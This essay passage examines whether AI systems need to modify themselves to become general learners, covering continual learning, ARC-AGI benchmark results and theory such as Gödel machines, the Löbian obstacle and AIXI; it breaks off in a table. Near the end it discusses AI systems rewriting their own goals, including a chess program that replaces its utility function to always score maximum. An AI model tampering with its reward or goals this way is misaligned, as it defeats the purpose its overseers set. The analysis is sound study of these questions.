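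Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that a network can get worse at learning new tasks as it is trained on more of them. They trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the last, about the same as a much simpler linear network. They fixed this by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values.

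The two obstacles make each other harder to overcome. Freezing old weights protects old knowledge but leaves less of the network free to learn. Resetting units restores the ability to learn, at the risk of erasing something useful. Dohare and colleagues limited that risk by resetting units that contributed little. Their networks were far smaller than a commercial language model, so it's unclear how quickly such a model would lose its ability to learn.

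### Methods and products

The simplest defence against forgetting is to mix old data with the new. Another is to freeze the original weights and train an adapter, which Transformer's article compares to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. This works for a small change, such as a revised recipe, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle manual would take far too many notes.

The training task also matters. In another of Saka's experiments, a model worked out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by asking yes-or-no questions. It then labelled new sets with the rule in its context, and Saka trained an adapter to give the same labels without the rule. The two models tested this way scored 0.83 and 0.88 without the rule, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 with it, and their performance on school mathematics didn't fall. Learning in the weights therefore need not damage existing abilities, though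 a rule about three numbers is much simpler than a new job.

Google researchers have tried changing the network's design. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, goes further by updating different parts of the network at different speeds, so that the fast parts respond at once to new information while the slow parts retain older knowledge. A model built this way, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

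HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in real use. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method is probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the Nested Learning paper, doubted that it would be enough by itself. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, however, argues that continual learning in the weights may be closer than people assume.

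Continual learning is further along in narrow systems. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested it on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn about each new configuration while older ones stayed in production, and keeping all the old sensor data is often impractical. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on new data. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec's commercial software for industrial cameras also has a continual-learning feature, for production lines that change.

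Among language models, the coding tool Cursor comes fairly close to continual learning. Its makers have retrained its code-suggestion model on whether users accept the suggestions, producing a new version every couple of hours. But engineers run this process, and the single shared model doesn't learn a particular user's project the way a colleague would. The start-up Engram is aiming for learning more like a colleague's. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram co-founder Jessy Lin says that models are now held back by their understanding of new situations, rather than by raw intelligence, and that Engram wants to build this understanding into the weights.

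### Whether a model has to learn on the job

Patel's 2025 essay makes the best-known argument that language models are held back by their inability to learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and picking out clips. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which impressed him, but they didn't get better. A human editor notices small things, thinks about what went wrong and improves over months. Patel thinks this ability to improve matters more than raw intelligence.

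Patel compared using written instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next, so nobody learns to play. He concluded that if progress stopped there, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032.

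*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds an argument based on AI companies' heavy spending on teaching models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A system that could learn like a person wouldn't need this training, because it could pick up the software at work. The spending does suggest that the companies didn't expect such a system immediately, but it doesn't show that one is far off. A company might reasonably train for Excel now and stop once it no longer has to.

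Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the main reply in a February 2026 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that a new programmer may need six months to get to know a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of learning on the job, and thought that together with broad training it might be enough. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Patel answered that programming is a special case because the code itself records in writing what a newcomer needs to know, and most jobs have no such record.

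Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in his newsletter Interconnects that Patel has described "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". One of Patel's examples supports this. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed it his version, its next suggestions were good, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. A harness could save the drafts and his rewrites instead of a summary of his taste. A hundred pairs at 300 tokens each come to 30,000 tokens, which fits easily in a modern context window.

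Video editing is much harder to handle this way. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. At that rate, a 40-hour week takes 80 million tokens, and six months take about two billion. A model would have to keep a small selection, and whoever chooses it must know in advance what will matter. Longer context windows and better notes can therefore replace a lot of on-the-job learning in text-based work, but much less in other work.

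Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he expected companies to release something they called continual learning soon, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Cursor's retraining and MVTec's cameras fit Patel's forecast better than Douglas's. However, a model can also do well without any lasting change to its weights, as Astra did when it scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

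### How much depends on self-modification and scale

Nearly all of this adaptability came without self-modification. In the work of Akyürek and colleagues, people chose the practice puzzles, the learning rate and when to stop. Kriuk similarly complains that prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning all depend on human choices, so that "the human has been moved, not removed". That's a fair criticism of how independent these systems are, but it also counts against premise 3 of the route claim. If people can make a system much more adaptable by choosing a good update rule for it, the system doesn't have to choose its own.

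Learning on the job may require self-modification. Liu thinks a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and learn without overwriting what it learned before. Such a system would be modifying itself. Even HOPE doesn't learn this way, because people still prepare its data. SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data, is an early attempt. The claim that self-modification is a route to artificial general intelligence is therefore more plausible for lasting learning in unpredictable work than for adaptability in general.

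When a model adapts within one narrow kind of task, scale matters less than GPT-3's results suggest. Akyürek and colleagues' models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters did equally well after test-time training. ARC Prize describes a system called CompressARC that has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. It solves 20% of the first ARC test.

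But small models can need a lot of computation when they are used. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) varied how much they trained two tiny models before and during the test. Showing the models about twenty times as many practice examples during the test improved the score in every comparison. For one of them, VARC, it also increased the computation for a full test from at most 18 hours on a graphics processor to more than 190. Pretraining raised VARC's best score only from 35.5% to 40.0%, but it nearly doubled the other model's, from 19.6% to 37.5%. More pretraining didn't always raise scores further.

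These tiny models can only solve grid puzzles. A system that has to adapt to both a legal contract and a broken spreadsheet still needs the broad knowledge that comes from large-scale pretraining, since a handful of examples can't supply it. Pretraining doesn't solve the problem of retaining what the system learns later, however, and Transformer's article mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more when they train on something new.

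## The ARC tests of learning on the spot

In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles, alongside his formal measure of intelligence. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't solve it by recalling the answer. The test, now in its third version, is the longest-running experiment on whether scale produces adaptability.

### Puzzles and games

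A puzzle from the first version, ARC-AGI-1, might show three pairs of grids. In the first grid of each pair, green lines run across a black background and some of them form closed loops. The second grid is the same except that the cells inside the loops are yellow. The solver gets a new grid of green lines and has to produce the matching second grid. This takes no knowledge beyond the difference between inside and outside.

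The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third version, calls this "core knowledge". The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, assumes test-takers know that objects hold together and that shapes can be symmetrical or have holes. The third version also assumes simple physics, such as gravity, and the idea that some objects pursue goals. The designers leave out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

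ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, still uses grid puzzles, but solving them takes several steps of reasoning. An average puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In the game cd82, one button turns a container, another dips it in paint, and the player must reproduce a picture shown in the top left corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 played it in spring 2026. By the fourth move it had identified the button that turned the container, and by the sixth it had detected the paint. But it never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 kept treating the game as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, an existing puzzle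 game.

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants got no instructions and one attempt at each game. They earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished.

When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that a typical person can. In the figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Eight of eleven people finished the game cd82, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. On a forum, momom2 called the comparison between people and machines "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a measure that guaranteed the result. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*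 makes a similar complaint about the second version, putting the proper human score at about 53% instead of the advertised 100%. These are good reasons not to treat 100% as average human performance, but they don't explain why machines score below 1%.

### The record so far

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (Chollet, ARC Prize, December 2024) covers the first years of the series. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on that year's competition, gives the newest results. The systems didn't all attempt the same hidden tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

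| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner, a search through hand-written programs | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3, a reasoning model | 75.7%; 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4.5, without reasoning | About 10% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
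| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 1–2% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four frontier models | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
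| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%; 99.9% with its reasoning preserved |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%; 100% with its reasoning preserved |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Language models grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5, but their scores on the first test rose only from zero to about 10%. Chollet told The Decoder that this showed the limits of scaling up pretraining. His conclusion has held up, since according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models still did poorly on the first test in March 2026 if they answered without reasoning.

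Other kinds of scale may still help. OpenAI's o3 gained about 12 points by using 172 times as much computation on its answers. But OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, so its score doesn't purely measure how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

### Very small networks

In 2025 some tiny systems achieved some of the best results for their size. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, well above GPT-4.5 on both and above o3 on ARC-AGI-2. The network starts with a rough answer and a set of working numbers. It revises the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats both steps up to 16 times.

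Training on the test puzzles' own solved examples is a more likely cause of these scores than repeated revision, which ARC Prize made the theme of its review of 2025 under the name "refinement loops". Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got almost the same scores, 44% and 7%, from a small ordinary transformer, so the special architecture can't be essential. He trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, using the training puzzles together with the solved examples in the test puzzles. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also found that tiny models always did better with more training on the test puzzles' examples, which supports this explanation.

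Vakde also points out that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles, which helps explain why so little prior knowledge is enough. A solver may not even need a neural network. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a program that searches for short rules scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle.

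The small networks have since fallen behind. In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard with a language model of 176 billion parameters, fitted onto four modest graphics processors. In this system, several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent checks their solutions. A small network can learn to solve grid puzzles surprisingly well, but the best systems so far have combined a large model with a good way of using it.

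### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a level

Chollet's idea of intelligence depends on how much experience a system needs, and ARC-AGI-3 measures experience by counting actions. A level's score is

(actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the system took)².

Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions. At launch, The Decoder reported, the baseline was the second-best player's action count, which here is 10. A system that took 20 actions would score (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%. On 14 April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median action count of the people who completed the level, which here is 14, so the same 20 actions would now score 49%.

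ARC Prize made the change because one lucky choice early in a level could decide whether a player matched the second-best person. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a system could make up for one bad level. A system that took 12 actions would get 136% by the formula, which the cap reduces to 115%. (The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives 115%.) ARC Prize estimates that the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point in total, so they explain almost none of the later progress.

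Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths. A system that plays the first four perfectly and never finishes the fifth scores 66.7% on that game. The final score is the average over all games.

The score does not penalize a system for thinking longer. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. Astra was therefore efficient in its use of experience but not of money. The score also doesn't account for what a system knew beforehand, although Chollet's formal measure does.

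### The same weights in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the provider adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts the conversation when it gets too long. Since Astra's weights were the same in both, the comparison comes close to an experiment on memory.

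| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two famous figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from about 36 to 80 points.

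With the adapter, the amount of reasoning barely affects Astra's score. It has a large effect in the standard harness, probably because the model has to work out much of the game again on every move. More reasoning partly makes up for the poor memory, but even at the maximum setting Astra scores far below its worst result with the adapter. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

The bottom row is puzzling because a model set to do no reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still improved its score by 61.5 points. Part of the gain may come from keeping a better record of the game. Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

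OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol about five weeks earlier. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

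OpenAI trains its models to work with both settings on, so part of the gap may come from testing them in unfamiliar conditions. ARC Prize still reports the standard score because every company's model gets the same simple interface, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with that interface. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a similar gap, scoring 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

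Better weights and better memory both made a large difference to Astra's result. With its reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra got nearly everything right on hidden games that the designers had made harder. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and Astra scored 62.7%.

A harness can also contain human solutions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Sol's score on the public games rose to 95.35%, although the team replayed low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize distrusts scores on public games because designers can tailor a harness to them. In its tests, one purpose-built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to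 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. This objection applies much less to the provider adapter, which preserves information without suggesting how to play.

### Why the scores rose

One explanation is that companies trained their models on similar tasks. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle given as a grid of numbers, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. A company could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The model would then have seen something close to almost any puzzle in the test.

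ARC Prize tried to prevent this in the third version by making the 110 hidden games unlike the 25 public ones. But nobody outside the companies can check whether they built other practice games. The speed of progress is at least suspicious, because the first test lasted about five years before a model did well on it, while scores on the third rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months.

But scores would also rise quickly if models had generally become better at learning. ARC Prize chooses tasks that current models do badly on, so scores on each version start low whatever the reason they later improve. Familiarity with other games also hurt models in spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wasted moves by treating new games as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Opus finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then got stuck on the second level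 because its wrong theory no longer worked.

Astra, by contrast, turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for its plans, according to ARC Prize. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms in the game. When ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote separate programs for finding its way through a maze, fighting guards and predicting patrols. This behaviour is hard to explain as recall of a particular game. Practice on other games might still have taught Astra the general method of exploring, writing down rules and testing them, but that would still be a real ability.

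*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) offers another explanation, that the scores depend on perception rather than planning. A language model receives the games as numbers, so it may have trouble seeing shapes. This may be part of the difficulty, but Opus 4.6 played one game almost perfectly with the right harness, which ARC Prize takes as evidence that perception isn't the limiting factor.

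The evidence is most direct for reasoning and memory, because researchers changed them without changing the weights. It is weakest for the idea that making pretrained models larger was enough, since models without reasoning barely improved on the first test over five years. Scale may still have enabled Astra to use its memory so well, but OpenAI has published nothing that would settle this.

None of this required Astra to change its weights while playing. Frieder's system also learned each ARC-AGI-3 game only through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. ARC-AGI-3 therefore gives little support to premise 3 of the route claim, that self-modification supplies adaptability.

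### ARC Prize's verdict and Chollet's expectations

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. That baseline isn't easy to beat, because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. Before launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It thought that an AI able to solve a game might still need far more exploration than a person.

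ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" but said it did not show that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they are much simpler and less open-ended than the real world. Buntz (2026) also notes in R&D World that Astra came only third on a broader index of model ability when it was released. But the skills tested by ARC-AGI-3 are evidently useful outside small games, since Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the same planning, memory and exploration in recent mathematical work, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

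Chollet's expectations have shifted with the results. In his December 2024 article on o3, he wrote that it had shown an ability to adapt that no earlier GPT model had, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" needed updating. The same month, he said that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

A year later, ARC Prize wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "well within the realm of science fiction". The 2026 technical report, which lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer, described them more mildly as "still well outside our reach". ARC Prize now plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. But most people don't find it easy to come up with such ideas either. If ARC-AGI-4 is hard for ordinary people too, a low score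 won't show that AI has failed to meet Chollet's criterion.

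## Self-modification in theory

Premise 3 of the route claim is that systems become better learners by changing themselves. The theory behind this is much older than language models, and much of it goes back to a short argument by the statistician I. J. Good.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

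The first step of Good's argument compares the machine with any single person, but a large team will probably have built it, and a machine that designs better than each member of a team doesn't necessarily design better than the whole team. The argument also leaves open how much each later generation improves. If each is 10% better than the last, ability starting at 100 rises to 110, 121, 133 and so on without limit. If each gain is half the previous one, ability rises to 110, 115, 117.5 and so on but never passes 120.

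Even if Good's argument works, it doesn't show that general intelligence requires self-modification. It begins with a machine that is already extremely intelligent and doesn't explain how it became so intelligent. Good thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Each machine in the argument also designs another machine rather than rewriting itself.

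### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives an exact account of a system that does rewrite itself. His imaginary computer can replace any part of its software, but only after proving that the replacement is an improvement. It works like this:

1. The initial program has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning method, acts in the world. A proof searcher runs alongside it.
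2. A utility function gives the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.
3. A set of axioms describes how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what each action costs, what the designers know about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. The axioms also include the full text of the initial program. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
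4. The proof searcher runs many small programs that try to write proofs from these axioms, and it gives more time to the shorter ones.
5. Before any rewrite, the searcher must prove that the utility of switching to the new program is greater than the utility of not switching.
6. Once it has a proof, and if there is still time to act on it, the machine runs the rewrite. This can replace everything in the software, including the proof searcher.

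"Not switching" in step 5 includes searching further and adopting a better rewrite later. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that switching now beats waiting for whatever the searcher might find next. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal in this sense, not in the sense that the new program is the best one possible. The result depends on the axioms, so a machine with false axioms could prove that a disastrous change is an improvement.

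One of his examples involves a lever. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose the machine will run for 1,000 steps. Pressing the lever takes one step and earns one point, and nothing else earns points. The initial problem solver spends its first 900 steps on preparation, so it would earn 100 points. After 100 steps, the searcher finds a rewrite that skips the remaining preparation and starts pressing. Installing it takes ten steps, and no rewrite can be installed in fewer.

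Switching now earns 1,000 − 100 − 10 = 890 points. Waiting earns 100 points if the machine never switches, and at most 889 if it switches later. The axioms contain all these facts, so the searcher can prove that switching is better, and the machine switches.

The new program only presses the lever. It can delete the proof searcher, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some dull environments a machine gets the most reward by "becoming dumb". This is a problem for premise 3 because an optimal rewrite can destroy a system's ability to learn. Self-modification improves learning only if the utility function and the environment reward learning.

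### Rewrites that the machine cannot prove

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore any useful rewrite whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much with such a rewrite either. But engineers rarely prove that a change will help. They try it and keep it if the results improve. The later Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests instead of proofs. Schmidhuber's machine can reason about probabilities, so it could prove that a successful test justifies a change, but only if its axioms connect test results with future performance.

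No checker can correctly approve or reject every possible rewrite. A proposed program could run the checker on its own code, then work badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions to argue that better tests can't remove this kind of failure and that only limits on computation can, such as a finite list of proposals and a bounded evaluation of each. The Gödel machine avoids wrong approvals by doing nothing when it has no proof, but it therefore misses some good rewrites.

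Finding a proof can also take far too long. If one of the small proof-writing programs would find a proof in *f* steps, the searcher needs roughly *f* ÷ *P* steps, where *P* is the share of time it gives that program. A program 100 bits long might get a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes the search about 10³⁰ times slower than running that program alone. The machine can speed up its searcher later, but it has to find the first proof with the original slow one.

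Language models may reduce the effort needed to justify self-modifications with proofs, since they can now write difficult proofs that a computer checks. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models is a reason to reconsider systems that must prove properties of their changes to themselves. This seems promising for changes with an exact specification. For example, a system can prove that a new sorting routine always returns a sorted list using only the rules of the programming language. But it would need a theory of research to prove that a new research method will lead to more discoveries, and better proof search doesn't provide one.

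### Trusting a successor

A self-modifying system also has to predict what its future self will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that for an agent inside the world, this future self is "just another part of the environment".

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. Suppose agent A acts only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. It considers building B, a faster agent with the same axioms and rule. A can show that B will act only after proving the action safe. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A also has to prove that whatever its own axioms prove about safety is true.

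Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, prevents an AI system A from proving in general that whatever its successor B proves safe is safe, if both use the same axioms. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a set of axioms can prove "if these axioms prove X, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. A would therefore have to prove the safety of each of B's possible actions in advance, which removes much of the point of building a faster B. This is known as the Löbian obstacle. A could instead give B weaker axioms, which A's own axioms can prove sound. But B would then have to give its successor even weaker ones, and each generation would be able to prove less.

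The obstacle affects the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good, and to prove that they will be, the machine has to prove that the conclusions of its future proofs will be true. The lever example avoids this obstacle because the new program doesn't prove anything.

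Researchers have tried several ways around the obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) found that a naive solution can let an agent put off an important task forever, with each version leaving it to the next. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes different logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Another option is for agents to reason with probabilities instead of certainties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, and sketches conditions under which they keep their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly relies on approximate trust over a limited period, and concludes that the formal obstacles limit recursive self-improvement without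 ruling it out. That seems right, since people also replace their tools and methods without proving that the new ones are safe.

### Whether general intelligence requires self-modification

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to learn tasks that its makers didn't foresee.
2. A system with a fixed way of learning will fail to learn some of these tasks.
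3. Only self-modification can prevent such failures.

Most definitions based on learning support premise 1, but premise 1 doesn't imply the other two. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed (2021) says an AGI should handle almost every domain of interest to people, but with virtually no "further changes, retraining, or finetuning of the parameters".

Taken literally, premise 2 is false if some self-modifying system can learn all the tasks, because a fixed program can simulate any self-modifying one. Suppose a program adds 1 to its first three inputs, then rewrites its code to double every later input. Given the number 5 four times, it outputs 6, 6, 6 and 10. A second program can produce the same outputs without changing its code. It stores the name of an operation in memory, starting with "add 1", changes the name to "double" after three inputs, and always applies the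 named operation. This method works for any program, since a universal computer can store the program as data and follow its instructions, including instructions to change that data. Even the Gödel machine runs on hardware that follows a fixed rule.

A defender of premise 2 can fairly reply that the second program still modifies itself, and that the part that changes is merely labelled "data". Whether a system counts as self-modifying therefore depends partly on where we draw the line between the program and its memory. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, draw it so that ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. In their framework, a standard reinforcement learning program follows a single rule for as long as it runs, even though it acts differently as it learns.

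AIXI, the ideal agent in Marcus Hutter's theory, is a clearer counterexample because its behaviour can change completely while its rule for choosing actions stays the same. At each step it considers every environment that a computer could simulate and that fits its experience so far. It gives simpler environments more weight, works out which plan has the highest expected reward, and takes the first action in that plan. Suppose only two environments are possible. In one, with a description 3 bits long, the left lever gives a reward. In the other, with a description 5 bits long, the right lever does. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives the first a probability of 80% and presses the left lever. If this gives no reward, it rules out the first environment and presses the right lever from then on.

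AIXI never rewrites itself, yet it gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Nobody can build it because it generally needs unlimited computation at every step. Hutter's theory also places the agent outside its environment, where nothing can damage or change its program. AIXI therefore shows that general intelligence doesn't logically require self-modification, but not that a real machine could do without it.

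A limited version, AIXI(*t*,*l*), shows why efficiency matters. It considers programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for up to *t* steps per decision. If *l* is 100, only about twelve characters of text, there are about 10³⁰ programs to run. A computer that could run 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 40,000 years for each decision. Schmidhuber's best argument for self-modification is that a fixed method like this will always be this slow, whereas a Gödel machine that starts with the same method could find a proof that it should switch to a faster one.

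This shows only that one particular fixed method is hopelessly slow. A fixed program that simulates a self-modifying one might take 50 steps for each step of the original, but it wouldn't be 10³⁰ times slower. A practical system needs to be able to change its methods, but it can keep them in memory while the program that runs them stays the same. Language models already do this to some extent when they imitate a step of training inside the context window while their weights stay fixed.

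Memory may be a more serious limit than fixed code. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that some problems an ordinary computer can learn become unlearnable on a machine with a small, fixed amount of lasting memory. By contrast, switching between two equally powerful kinds of computer changes how much computation learning takes but hardly changes how many examples it needs. A language model with a limited context window might therefore gain more from a good system for storing and retrieving information than from being allowed to rewrite its code.

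Premise 3 also overlooks help from outside, since a model's makers can change its way of learning and release a new version.

So a generally intelligent system doesn't logically need to modify itself. Limits on time and memory make it more plausible that a practical system would have to, but none of these theorems proves it. The answer depends on how good fixed methods can get and how quickly people can improve them, and both need to be tested by experiment.

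### Whether a system would keep its goals

A system that can rewrite its code might also rewrite its goals. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would avoid changing its goals, because its present goals are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them. Everitt and colleagues showed that whether a system does so depends on how it evaluates the future.

One example is a chess program that receives rewards for winning. A bug in the text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has ten games left and would win six if it kept its original goal. After the change, it would have no reason to play well, so it would win only one.

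| Type of agent | How it evaluates the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
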